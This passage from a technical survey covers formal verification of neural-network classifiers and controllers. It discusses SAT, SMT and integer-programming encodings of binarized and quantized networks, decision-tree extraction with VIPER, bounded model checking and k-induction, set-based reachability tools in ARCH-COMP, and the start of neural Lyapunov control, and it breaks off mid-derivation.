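Narodytska and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had a layer of 200 neurons, three layers of 100 and an output layer. It also reduced each grey pixel to a single true/false value, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The networks classified 95.7% of ordinary digits correctly, 71% of rotated digits and 70% of digits with part of a photograph in the background.

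The condition was local robustness to changes of up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels in every pixel. An average query had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, although the network has only about 500 neurons.

The team gave these queries to the SAT solver Glucose either as a whole formula or split after the first layer. In the split version, the solver looks for a first-layer output that some allowed image produces, then checks whether the other layers turn it into a wrong label. If they don't, it identifies which of the first layer's values are responsible and rules out every combination that contains them, much like a learned clause. The team also used SCIP, an integer programming solver, which handles linear inequalities over whole numbers.

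The table shows how many of 200 images each method solved within 300 seconds when pixels could change by one grey level. Solving an image means either proving robustness or finding a counterexample.

| Images | Whole formula | Split formula | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 180 | 171 | 130 |
| Rotated digits | 179 | 197 | 125 |
| Digits on a photograph | 191 | 191 | 143 |

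The networks did less well than the solver. For digits on photographic backgrounds, the split search proved robustness for 138 images when the perturbation was limited to one grey level, 21 at three levels and 4 at five. At five levels, it found counterexamples for 112 others.

### Training a network for the solver

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed both the solver and the training. Their solver, MiniSatCS, stores each cardinality constraint as it is and counts how many of its literals are true or false so far. For example, if BRAKE is false and NEAR is true, it deduces that FAST and LIGHTS are both false. This made checks more than a hundred times faster than with an unmodified SAT solver.

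Two changes to the training had an even larger effect. The first made more weights zero, which removes their inputs from the vote. An earlier method set small weights to zero but left few zeros in some layers. In one digit network, 81% of all weights were zero, but only 16% of those in the first layer were. Jia and Rinard trained a separate on/off switch for each weight, which made at least 83% of the weights in every layer zero. The average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.59% to 97.35%.

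The second change lowers the thresholds. MiniSatCS writes each neuron as "at most b of these literals are true". If b is 2, three true literals determine the output, but if b is 148, the solver may have to assign 149 literals first. Jia and Rinard therefore added a penalty for values of b above 5. In a larger digit network, the average b fell from 148.3 to 2.7 and the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds. Accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. On small colour photographs, it fell much more, from 53.91% to 35.17%.

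A third change made the networks more robust. During training, a quick search follows the slope of the network's output to find altered images that fool it. The slope of a binarized neuron is zero almost everywhere, so the search has to use the slope of a smooth substitute. With the usual substitute, the quick search failed to find an altered image that fooled the network for 22.79% of the colour photographs. The exact verifier could prove robustness for only 11.13%, so about half of those images were vulnerable. Adjusting the substitute during training and adding counterexamples from MiniSatCS raised the proved share to 22.55%.

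The next table compares the larger binarized networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The allowed change is expressed as a fraction of the full brightness range, and each cell lists the binarized network's value first.

| Images and allowed change | Seconds per check | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 0.11 / 157 | 97.46% / 98.95% | 91.68% / 95.6% |
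| Digits, 0.3 | 0.12 / 204 | 96.36% / 97.54% | 77.59% / 59.6% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 0.18 / 366 | 47.35% / 61.41% | 30.49% / 41.4% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 0.18 / 422 | 35.00% / 42.81% | 22.55% / 19.8% |

The figures for the ordinary networks come from an earlier paper, so differences in hardware may account for part of the gap in time, though hardly for a factor of a thousand. The binarized networks' lead in the second and fourth rows is less certain, because the verifier for the ordinary networks ran out of time on 24.1% and 5.4% of the images in those rows. If most of those images are robust, the ordinary networks are ahead in every row.

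A Boolean encoding also makes complicated conditions easy to write. Jia and Rinard combined two digit classifiers into a system that rejects an image when the networks disagree. A counterexample must then make both networks choose the same wrong label, a condition written as an "or" over the nine wrong labels. The solver took 0.003 seconds on average and found a counterexample in 17.21% of cases, compared with 22.41% for the better network alone. Accuracy fell from 96.36% to 93.32%.

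These speeds depend on how the networks were trained. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the general problem is NP-complete by turning CNF formulas into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did for ReLU networks. Its construction is simpler because a binarized network's inputs can only be true or false.

### Certificates and an aircraft controller

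Binarized networks avoid most of the rounding problems described in the section on VNN-LIB because their neurons compute only by counting, but a bug in the solver could still produce a false proof. According to *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), the standard proof format for SAT solvers does not support the constraints that make MiniSatCS fast, so another program cannot check MiniSatCS's "unsatisfiable" answers without further work. The paper uses an equivalent form of the constraints that a program can translate into clauses or into inequalities over 0-1 variables.

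Such inequalities describe a neuron very compactly. If near, fast, lights and brake are each 0 or 1, two lines replace the six clauses of the brake neuron:

near + fast + lights ≥ 2·brake  
near + fast + lights ≤ 1 + 2·brake

Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, used integer programming to check digit classifiers and a binarized collision-avoidance controller for aircraft. They compared the running time with that of leading verifiers for ordinary networks and concluded that the time saved might justify the difficulty of training a binarized one. The SAT solver Glucose was more successful than the integer programming solver SCIP on the digits, but it remains open whether a SAT solver would also have been faster on the aircraft controller.

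### Networks with several bits per number

Many deployed networks lie between these extremes. They are quantized, which means they store each number in a few bits, typically 4 to 8, to save memory and time. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) mentions a Tesla driving computer built for 8-bit networks.

A quantized neuron computes a weighted sum, divides it by a power of two, rounds down and cuts off the result at both ends of the allowed range. Take inputs x and z from 0 to 7 and

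u = (3x − 2z)/4, rounded down and limited to 0 to 7

For x = 5 and z = 3, the fraction is 2.25, so u is 2. A condition that requires u to be above 2 holds here over the real numbers but fails on the quantized network. A proof about the real-valued network therefore does not cover the quantized one. Rounding also turns the two linear pieces of a ReLU into a step function with far too many steps for a solver to treat each as a separate case.

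Bit-vector theory describes these operations exactly. The solver Boolector, which Henzinger and colleagues used, can translate them into clauses over single bits, including a small circuit for every multiplication. Three simplifications shorten the formula:

- If bounds show that a sum never reaches one of the cut-offs, the encoding leaves that cut-off out.
- Each variable gets only as many bits as its bounds require.
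- Repeated work is shared. Once the formula contains 3x, for instance, it can express 6x by shifting the bits one place.

The team tested the encoding on a 6-bit digit classifier with about 52,650 parameters. The table shows how many robustness checks the same solver solved with each encoding.

| Largest change per pixel | Checks | Earlier encoding | New encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
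| 2 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 54 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out cut-offs. Without that step, the number of solved checks fell from 318 to 88. Removing either one of the other two steps lowered it only to 315 or 316.

To explain why quantized networks are so hard to check, Henzinger and colleagues also proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard when conditions on the outputs may use bitwise operations. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long that takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

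The proof turns a statement with "for all" and "there exists" into a single search. One example is "for every a there is a b that differs from a", where a and b are each true or false. The network produces a constant A = 01, which lists the two possible values of a. Its input B also has two bits, one for the choice of b in each case. The search is for a B that differs from A in every bit, and the answer is B = 10. Each additional "for all" variable doubles the length of these lists. Twenty such variables require numbers with 1,048,576 bits, but the query stays short because specifying that width takes only seven digits.

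No real controller uses such numbers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) write in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that the result has been widely misunderstood. They prove that the problem is NP-complete for quantized networks with fixed precision, as it is over the real numbers.

The two teams disagree about where the extra hardness comes from. Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the networks, because solving the conditions alone is only NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer language for conditions. Their own results suggest that neither the networks nor the language is enough alone, since at fixed precision the problem stays NP-complete even with bit-by-bit conditions. The proof of PSPACE-hardness also relies on writing a huge width in a few digits. For an 8-bit controller, NP-completeness is the relevant result,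 and solving is slow because of the size and structure of the formulas.

### A decision tree is a DNF

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, usually on one input at a time. Here is a small one for the car:

- If d < 20, test v > 5. If so, brake, otherwise coast.
- If d ≥ 20, test v > 15. If so, brake, otherwise coast.

Each path from the first test to an action is a set of literals joined by "and". The rule for an action joins its paths by "or", which makes it a DNF:

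brake: (d < 20 and v > 5) or (d ≥ 20 and v > 15)  
coast: (d < 20 and v ≤ 5) or (d ≥ 20 and v ≤ 15)

Every state follows exactly one path through a decision tree, so "not brake" is the rule for coasting. This avoids the enormous number of alternatives that negating a DNF can normally produce (see the first section). To check the braking rule, the solver adds d < 20 and v > 5 to each coasting path. The first path contradicts v > 5 and the second contradicts d < 20, so the rule holds. A tree with 385 paths needs at most 385 such checks, each comparing only a few intervals.

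Robustness is just as easy to calculate. At d = 10 and v = 8, the tree brakes. The nearest coasting state has v = 5, so the tree still brakes if each input changes by less than 3.

### VIPER: copying a network into a tree

Good trees are hard to train directly for control tasks. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a neural network first and use it as a teacher. Their method, VIPER, works in rounds:

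1. The network controls the system, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. A standard algorithm trains a tree on these records.
3. The tree controls the system. It makes mistakes and reaches states that the network would have avoided, and the program records what the network would have done there.
4. The program trains a new tree on all the records, and the third and fourth steps repeat. At the end, it keeps the best tree.

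VIPER also weights each state by how much the choice of action matters there. It estimates the difference in future reward between the network's highest-rated action and the worst one. This difference is small on an empty road and large just behind a slower car. States with a large difference appear more often in the training data, so training devotes more of the tree's tests to them. For the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same procedure without this weighting needed 7,967.

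| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah (simulated running) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three trees reached the maximum reward, and the fourth fell about 4% short. The properties Bastani and colleagues could prove varied much more. For Atari Pong, they had no formula for the ball's motion, so they checked only robustness, at five random states. Each check took under three seconds. Reluplex, applied to a network for the same game, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

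The goal is to prove that the tree never loses a simplified game in which a wall replaces the opponent. The field is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half should return there within 40 steps. If it always does, the same argument applies after each return, and the game never ends. The query encodes 40 steps of the ball and the tree, and the solver searches for a starting state in the upper half from which the ball does not return.

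The SMT solver Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it, although the decision tree controlling the paddle had scored perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this by either adding a test at the top of the tree or making the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

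In the cart-pole task, a cart has to keep a pole upright. A tree with a single test was enough, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. The team also tried to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles into the upright position. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, despite their perfect rewards, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The team had to extract a new tree from a controller calculated from the equations of motion.

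*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER's trees as too large for people to follow. A solver can easily handle a tree of 769 nodes, but engineers may struggle to understand one. Bastani and colleagues repaired the simplified game by examining the counterexample by hand in a tree of 31 nodes. Finding a similar repair would be much harder in the half-cheetah tree, which has 9,757 nodes.

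### Searching for a policy that meets the constraints

An engineer can also specify a form for the controller and let a solver search for one that fits it. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems with a finite number of states and known probabilities. Its tool combines Z3 with a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the expected reward of a policy and acts as the theory solver.

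In the example, a beetle has to reach a target on a small grid of coloured tiles, where a fountain sprays it in a random direction. The beetle must always go the same way on tiles of the same colour, and different ways on blue and yellow tiles. Suppose Z3 has chosen north for yellow, south for red and west for blue, but nothing yet for green. The model checker calculates the best result that any choice for green could still achieve. That result is too low, so Z3 must change an earlier choice. With these choices the beetle never reaches a tile where the direction for red matters, so the learned clause rules out combining north for yellow with west for blue, whatever the choice for red.

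A constraint can also require that the policy fit into a decision tree of a given size. The tool can then find the smallest tree that achieves the required reward, or prove that no tree of the given size does. The tool can also search for a single policy that works in several environments, such as three with different starting tiles. VIPER does not guarantee the smallest tree, but it works for continuous positions and speeds, while the method of Heck and colleagues needs a finite model that lists every state and its probabilities.

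### Does the proof apply to the original network?

A common objection to extracted trees is that a proof about the tree doesn't cover the network it came from. Bastani and colleagues note that in simplified Pong, the original network did not have the tree's fault at the edge of the screen, but they could not tell whether it had others, and the proof for the repaired tree doesn't show whether it did.

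A proof of equivalence would close the gap. Narodytska and colleagues describe a query that searches for an input that two binarized networks label differently. If there is none, every condition proved for one network also holds for the other. But for a tree and an ordinary network, this query will nearly always find a difference. The small brake network from the first section brakes when ReLU(v − 4) is greater than 0.1·ReLU(d − 15). For gaps above 15 metres, the boundary between braking and not braking is the sloping line v = 4 + 0.1(d − 15). A tree that tests one input at a time can only follow this line in steps, so the two disagree near it however many tests the tree has. Engineers could restrict the query to states where the condition applies, but they would then have to search the whole network, and could just as well check the condition directly on the network.

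The objection no longer applies if the tree replaces the network on the actual system. The network is then used only to train the tree, and its faults matter only if the tree copies them, in which case the solver can find them. Binarized networks also avoid the problem, because the network that the solver checks is the one that runs. The remaining drawback is the loss of performance, which was zero or small for the control tasks with a few numbers as inputs, about one percentage point for handwritten digits, and 8 to 14 points for colour photographs.

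The Atari Pong network worked from images, but its tree needs the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. As with a controller that uses a camera, another program has to extract these numbers from the image, and the robustness results do not cover that program's mistakes. Bastani and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs need a model of the system's motion in terms of such numbers anyway.

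## Cart-pole and congestion control: conditions over many time steps

The small brake network from the first section always brakes when the gap d is under 20 metres and the closing speed v is over 5 metres per second, but this does not prevent a crash. Its brake demand is

u = ReLU(v − 4) − 0.1·ReLU(d − 15)

Suppose the network runs once per second, and in that second the gap shrinks by v and the closing speed falls by u. Here is what happens if the car starts 19 metres behind the other one with a closing speed of 9:

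| Second | d | v | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 9 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.4 | 4 | – |

The braking rule holds at every step, because v is already below 5 after the first second. But the network stops braking once the closing speed falls to 4, and the car hits the one in front during the fourth second. Finding this fault requires a query that covers several decisions and the motion between them.

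### One copy per step

Bounded model checking writes such a query by copying the controller and the physics once for each step. The copies share variables, so the gap and speed at the end of one step are the inputs of the next. For the car, the query joins these parts by "and":

- the start: 18 ≤ d0 ≤ 20 and 8 ≤ v0 ≤ 9
- for each step t: the network's equations for ut, the gap d(t+1) = dt − vt and the speed v(t+1) = vt − ut
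- the negated condition: d1 ≤ 0 or d2 ≤ 0 or d3 ≤ 0 or d4 ≤ 0

The query is unsatisfiable with three steps, since the gap is still at least 0.7 metres, but satisfiable with four. An "unsatisfiable" answer therefore rules out a crash only within the number of steps in the query, and a crash may still happen one step later.

Each copy also has its own ReLU phases. A network with 300 ReLUs, like those of ACAS Xu, needs 3,000 phase variables for ten steps, which raises the number of phase combinations from about 10^90 to about 10^903. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) give the general rule that t calls of a network with n nodes raise the worst case from 2^n to 2^(t·n). As in the single-step case, most of these combinations never occur, but the solver has to rule them out.

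### Cart-pole with iSAT3

Bastani and colleagues could check ten steps of cart-pole in 1.5 seconds because their controller was a tree with a single test and their physics was linear. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues tried the task with a neural network and the full equations of motion. The network reads the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and outputs the force on the cart. It uses sigmoid activations, and the physics contains sines and cosines, so the query involves transcendental arithmetic, which no algorithm can decide in general.

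The team used iSAT3, an SMT solver that keeps an interval of possible values for each variable and narrows these intervals. Suppose h = x + y, with h between 1 and 9, x between 1 and 3, and y between 4 and 10. The sum is at least 5, so h must lie between 5 and 9. Since h is at most 9 and x is at least 1, y is at most 8. When the solver can't narrow the intervals further, it splits one in half and tries one of the halves. It learns clauses from conflicts as a SAT solver does. It may end without a definite answer and return a small box that might contain a solution.

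iSAT3 does not accept differential equations. The team therefore approximated each control step of 20 milliseconds by ten smaller steps and wrote out all the calculations, which took more than 400 constraints. Within a limit of 15 minutes and 8 GB of memory, the solver managed only three control steps for a simple condition and two for a harder one. Three steps are 0.06 seconds of balancing.

Scheibler and colleagues found two main causes. The first is that iSAT3, to avoid narrowing intervals endlessly, discards a new bound if it improves the old one too little. The intervals therefore stay wider than necessary, which leads to more conflicts and more guesses. Requiring a smaller improvement would have created millions of new literals.

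The other cause is the order in which the solver updates intervals. Suppose h1 = x + h2 and h2 = x², and the interval of x has just changed. If the solver updates h1 before h2, it has to update h1 again afterward. The cart-pole formula contains hundreds of constraints linked in this way.

To avoid both problems, the team added five functions to the solver. One calculates the network's force, and the others calculate the next position, speed, angle and angular speed. The solver then handles only the five important variables at each step, and the intermediate results stay inside the functions.

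| Condition | Steps | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 660 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Simple | 500 | out of memory | 75 seconds |
| Harder | 2 | 78 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Harder | 10 | timeout | 1.7 seconds |

The 500 steps cover ten seconds, but the simple condition only concerns which states are reachable from a given range of starting states. Finding those states mostly means calculating forward from inputs to outputs. The harder condition concerns whether the system can reach a certain set of states, so the solver also has to deduce inputs from outputs, which is difficult with nested exponential functions. The largest test of this condition covered 0.2 seconds. The intervals also widen with every rounded operation, and the team needed 1,024-bit numbers for 500 steps. Scheibler and colleagues conclude that their method handles only short time spans and very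 basic conditions.

### Congestion control and k-induction

A congestion controller decides how fast a computer sends data over a network. If the computer sends too fast, the network loses or delays packets, and if it sends too slowly, capacity is wasted. The controller runs indefinitely, so a proof that covers only a few steps is of limited use. In a learned controller called Aurora, a neural network takes statistics about the most recent sending periods, such as packet loss and delay, as input and raises, keeps or lowers the rate.

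Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool, whiRL, to check Aurora and two other learned controllers: Pensieve, which chooses the quality of the next piece of a streamed video, and DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a computing cluster. These controllers suit verification because their networks are fairly small and experts chose their inputs, so a condition such as "no packet loss and almost no delay" can be written as a few inequalities. There is no known formula for a condition such as "a pedestrian is visible".

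The conditions are of two types. A safety condition requires that something bad never happens. For example, Aurora should not lower its rate when the recent statistics are excellent. A liveness condition requires that something good eventually happens. For example, Aurora should eventually raise its rate if the statistics stay excellent. No finite run can violate a liveness condition, so whiRL also has a bounded version, which requires that the rate not stay too low for too long.

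The first version of whiRL combined bounded model checking with the verifier Marabou. It confirmed some requirements and found scenarios in which the controllers broke others. But according to *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021), it could not prove most useful conditions without strong assumptions, such as that every run ends after very few steps. Amir, Schapira and Katz added k-induction to whiRL 2.0, which can prove a condition for runs of any length.

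A much simpler controller than Aurora is enough to show how this works. It reads the delays p and q of the last two periods, on a scale where everything from 0 to 1 counts as excellent, and changes the rate by

u = p − q + 0.6

If the delay rises sharply, u is negative and the rate falls. The condition is that the rate eventually rises if network conditions stay excellent. In any run that violates it, after some point u is never positive, so the run contains sequences of every length in which the rate never rises. To prove the condition, it is enough to show that for some length, no such sequence is possible from any starting state.

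For k = 1, the solver looks for a single step with u ≤ 0 and finds one, such as p = 0.1 and q = 0.8. This doesn't violate the condition, since the rate may rise in the next step. For k = 2, the next delay r comes in, and the query is

p − q + 0.6 ≤ 0 and q − r + 0.6 ≤ 0

The first inequality requires q to be at least 0.6, so the second requires r to be at least 1.2. But r is at most 1, so the query is unsatisfiable. This proves that the rate rises at least once in any two steps, however long the excellent conditions last.

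For a safety condition, the solver instead looks for k steps that start in any state and end in a bad one. If no such sequence exists, and bounded model checking has ruled out a bad state in the first few steps, the condition holds forever. If a sequence does exist, it may start in a state that the system never reaches, so the result is inconclusive. The tool then increases k and tries again. It can also exclude unreachable states with an invariant, which Amir and colleagues find semi-automatically.

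Aurora's input is a sliding window of past statistics, which keeps the queries smaller. Each new state drops the oldest set of statistics and adds a new one, so with a history of five periods, three consecutive states contain seven different sets instead of fifteen. The environment can return any statistics that satisfy the premise, so the proof needs no model of the internet. However, a sender that keeps raising its rate will eventually fill the network, and a condition about excellent statistics no longer applies once they deteriorate.

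### A robot steered by LiDAR

k-induction may need a large k, and each increase adds another copy of the network. Checking one step at a time avoids the copies, provided that the results can be combined afterwards. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, do this for a robot that moves among known obstacles. A LiDAR scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions, and a ReLU network turns these distances into a control command.

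The first difficulty is describing what the LiDAR scanner measures. Suppose one laser beam points right, towards a wall at x = 10. A robot at horizontal position x measures a distance of 10 − x. If a box in the lower part of the room has its left side at x = 6, a robot level with the box and to its left measures 6 − x. The distance therefore jumps as the robot moves up past the box's upper edge. Sun and colleagues divide the floor into regions along the lines where a beam switches from one obstacle edge to another. Within a region, each beam always hits the same edge, so the whole LiDAR image is a linear function of the robot's position, provided the scanner keeps a fixed orientation.

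Regions on the floor, combined with small ranges for the robot's other state variables, give a finite list of abstract states. For each pair of these, the solver checks whether the robot can get from the first to the second in one step. The query joins the following by "and":

- the robot's current state lies in the first abstract state and its next state in the second
- the LiDAR image is the linear function for the current region
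- the robot moves according to its linear equations of motion
- each ReLU obeys the linear constraints of its phase, active or inactive

The solver searches as in DPLL(T) and learns a clause from each small set of contradictory constraints. The program starts with every transition marked as possible and deletes each one whose query is unsatisfiable.

This leaves a map of possible moves. Suppose it contains A → A, B → C, C → obstacle and D → A. The program marks the obstacle as unsafe, then C, because it leads to the obstacle, and then B, because it leads to C. After that, it finds no more states to mark. A robot that starts in A or D never hits the obstacle. This guarantee covers any number of steps, as a control envelope's does, but it comes from a list of states instead of a proof about the physics.

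The method is conservative. The map marks B as unsafe even if the robot always enters B on the left and only robots on the right of B can reach C. However, the method's definition of safety covers the robot's position only at the time steps, so a fast robot could pass through a thin obstacle between two steps.

The partition greatly restricts the phases. In one region, only 11 of the 4.3 billion phase combinations were possible for a network with 32 ReLUs. Sun and colleagues therefore look for impossible combinations once per region and reuse the resulting clauses for every transition out of it. For a network with 82 ReLUs in one layer, this reduced the transition check from 50 seconds to 0.5. With 102 ReLUs, the check took 7 seconds with the clauses and more than an hour without them.

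Preparing a region also takes time, which depends strongly on the number of layers. It took 43 seconds for 102 ReLUs in one layer, 293 seconds for the same number in two layers, and 3.5 hours for 62 ReLUs in three layers. With 298 laser beams and obstacles with 12 corners in total, the floor splits into 142,487 regions. Preparing them one after another would take more than four days, even at the 2.8 seconds per region measured for the 32-ReLU network. The program limits the number of transition checks by first testing groups of neighbouring regions together.

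### Turning a temporal condition into a network

Many requirements set conditions on particular time steps. For example, a robot may have to reach its charging station between steps 75 and 100 and stay out of two other areas until then. Temporal logic can express this with operators such as "always from step a to step b" and "eventually between step a and step b". VNN-LIB has no such operators, but *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) shows how to translate these conditions into an ordinary ReLU network, called STL2NN.

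The method first gives each condition a number instead of true or false. The number is positive if the condition holds, and its size shows by how much. For d > 0, the number is d. "And" takes the smaller of two numbers and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest number over all its time steps, and "eventually" the largest.

In the car's crash, the gaps from second 0 to second 4 are 19, 10, 5.6, 1.6 and −2.4. The margin for "always d > 0" is the smallest gap, −2.4, so the condition fails. The margin for "eventually v < 4.2 between seconds 1 and 3" is the largest of −0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the condition holds with a margin of 0.2. Joining the two conditions with "and" gives the smaller margin, −2.4.

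Only minimum and maximum are left to translate, and ReLUs can calculate both. For two numbers x and y,

min(x, y) = 0.5·(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x))

For x = 3 and y = 5, this is 0.5·(8 − 0 − 0 − 2) = 3. Changing the last two minus signs to plus gives the maximum, 5. For longer lists, the network compares the numbers in pairs, then the winners, as in a knockout tournament. A list of 100 numbers needs seven rounds.

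The team puts this network behind a chain of copies of the controller and the physics. The combined network takes the starting state as input and returns the condition's number as output. The temporal condition is then a single atom on a single output, which a standard verifier for ReLU networks can check. But the physics must also be linear or a ReLU network. For nonlinear systems, Hashemi and colleagues trained a second network on more than a million examples to predict the next state. The proof then applies to the second network's predictions, and their difference from the real physics remains unchecked.

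The calculations used star sets, which represent all the outputs that a network can produce from a region of inputs. One condition required the system to reach one area and avoid two others over 100 steps, and was assigned a value that is positive when the condition holds. An exact calculation took 1,167 seconds and showed that this value was between 0.0150 and 0.0161 for every starting state, so the condition holds. An approximate calculation took 35 seconds but gave a range from −0.0319 to 0.0256, which includes both negative and positive values and is therefore inconclusive. For a cruise-control condition with a larger margin, the approximation was enough and took 24 seconds, compared with 260 for the exact calculation.

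More complicated conditions can take much longer to check. Proving that the system visits two areas in order within 32 steps took 78 seconds, while adding a third area and three steps raised this to 1,955 seconds. Adding a fourth area raised the time only to 2,369 seconds. When the team moved the time window for the last area from 8–9 steps to 9–10, the exact calculation showed that some starting states violate the condition.

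For networks with other activation functions, the team combined samples of the condition's value with a limit on how quickly that value can change. If the value is at least 0.3 at every corner of a box and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, it stays positive throughout the box as long as the box's diameter is below 0.15. The team split boxes that failed this test into smaller ones.

### Set-based tools in the annual competition

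Since 2019, tool developers have compared closed-loop verifiers in a category of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that publishes results without ranking the tools. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV as the five participants. All but NNV returned the next year for the same 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

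These tools begin with all allowed starting states and calculate, for each time step, a set that contains every state the system can reach. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the condition holds. None of the tools uses a SAT or SMT solver to search for a single violating run.

How a tool represents the set of states strongly affects how tight its bounds are. For example, if a system has x' = x + u with the controller u = −0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1, then x halves at every step. A tool that tracks only intervals puts u between −0.5 and 0.5 and therefore x' between −1.5 and 1.5, because intervals don't record that u always opposes x. After ten steps, its interval reaches from −58 to 58, while the true range is about ±0.001. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use polynomials that preserve much of the dependence between u and x, plus an error term.

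The next table gives the 2026 solving times in seconds for some of the benchmarks. A dash means that the tool reported no result.

| Benchmark | Time span | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 6 s | 412 | 135 | not proved |
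| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | 10 s | 227 (smaller start set) | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unknown | – | unknown |

Apart from cart-pole, the benchmarks that the tools solve cover about 10 to 50 control steps, and most have nonlinear physics. iSAT3 was tested beyond ten steps only on its simple condition, which needed mostly forward calculation, so its special functions had already brought it closer to the set-based approach. Training matters here, as it does for binarized networks. In the navigation benchmark, CORA was about 180 times as fast on the controller trained with sets of states as on the one trained with single points.

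Cart-pole is still hard because the controller acts every 20 milliseconds, so ten seconds require 500 calls of the network, and the enclosing set can grow at each one. Only CORA proved the condition, and only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, which leaves 0.4^4, or about 2.6%, of the original set of starting states. Spacecraft docking, where the permitted speed is a nonlinear function of the distance, remained unsolved. JuliaReach could prove it only with the range of starting speeds cut in half.

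This approach is incomplete because the calculated set may be too large, so the system may be safe even if the set touches an unsafe state. The tools find violations by simulating individual runs, and CORA confirms a violating run with a rigorous calculation. If the simulations miss a rare violation and the set is too large, the answer is "unknown". Dividing the starting set makes the result more precise, but CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 parts for the quadrotor, which explains much of its long running time.

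The proofs also cover only a fixed time span, usually a few seconds, and most cover only a small set of starting states. The networks have at most a thousand neurons. The conditions usually require the system to reach or avoid a simple region, without the many alternatives in the aircraft queries from the section on vertical collision avoidance.

The benchmarks include a smaller version of that aircraft system. Its condition requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools are limited to a pilot who always chooses the middle value or always chooses the worst. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove safety for the middle value and find a violation for the worst. JuliaReach checks only the middle value, so it reports this case as "verified" even though the full condition is known to be violated.

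immrax changes the system in a different way. It lets the network react continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and it reports a violation for the single pendulum, which the other three tools prove safe. Sasaki and colleagues list its attitude-control result as a violation in their table but describe it as a proof in their text. The competition still specifies its conditions in plain text files, and the organisers suggest a standard format like VNN-LIB that would also state the control interval and how the controller and the physics are connected.

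## Neural Lyapunov control: a stability condition checked by SMT

The cart-pole proofs in the last section stop at ten seconds because each further step adds another copy of the network or widens the set of states the tool must track. A Lyapunov function removes the time limit. It assigns a number V to every state, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls along every path the controlled system can take. A system with such a function settles at its target, and the solver can check these conditions at individual states instead of following whole paths.

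### A cart and three candidates

A cart with position x and speed v should come to rest at x = 0. Its controller sets the acceleration to −x − v. A natural first choice for V is x² + v². Its rate of change, written V′, follows from the chain rule:

V′ = 2x·v + 2v·(−x − v) = −2v²

V never rises, but V′ is zero whenever the speed is zero, for example at x = 1 and v = 0. The condition requires V > 0 and V′ < 0 in every state other than the target. These are two atoms joined by "and", so the negation has two alternatives:

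V ≤ 0 or V′ ≥ 0

The state x = 1, v = 0 satisfies the second one, so the first candidate fails.

A product term gives V = x² + c·x·v + v², where training can adjust the number c. The rate of change becomes

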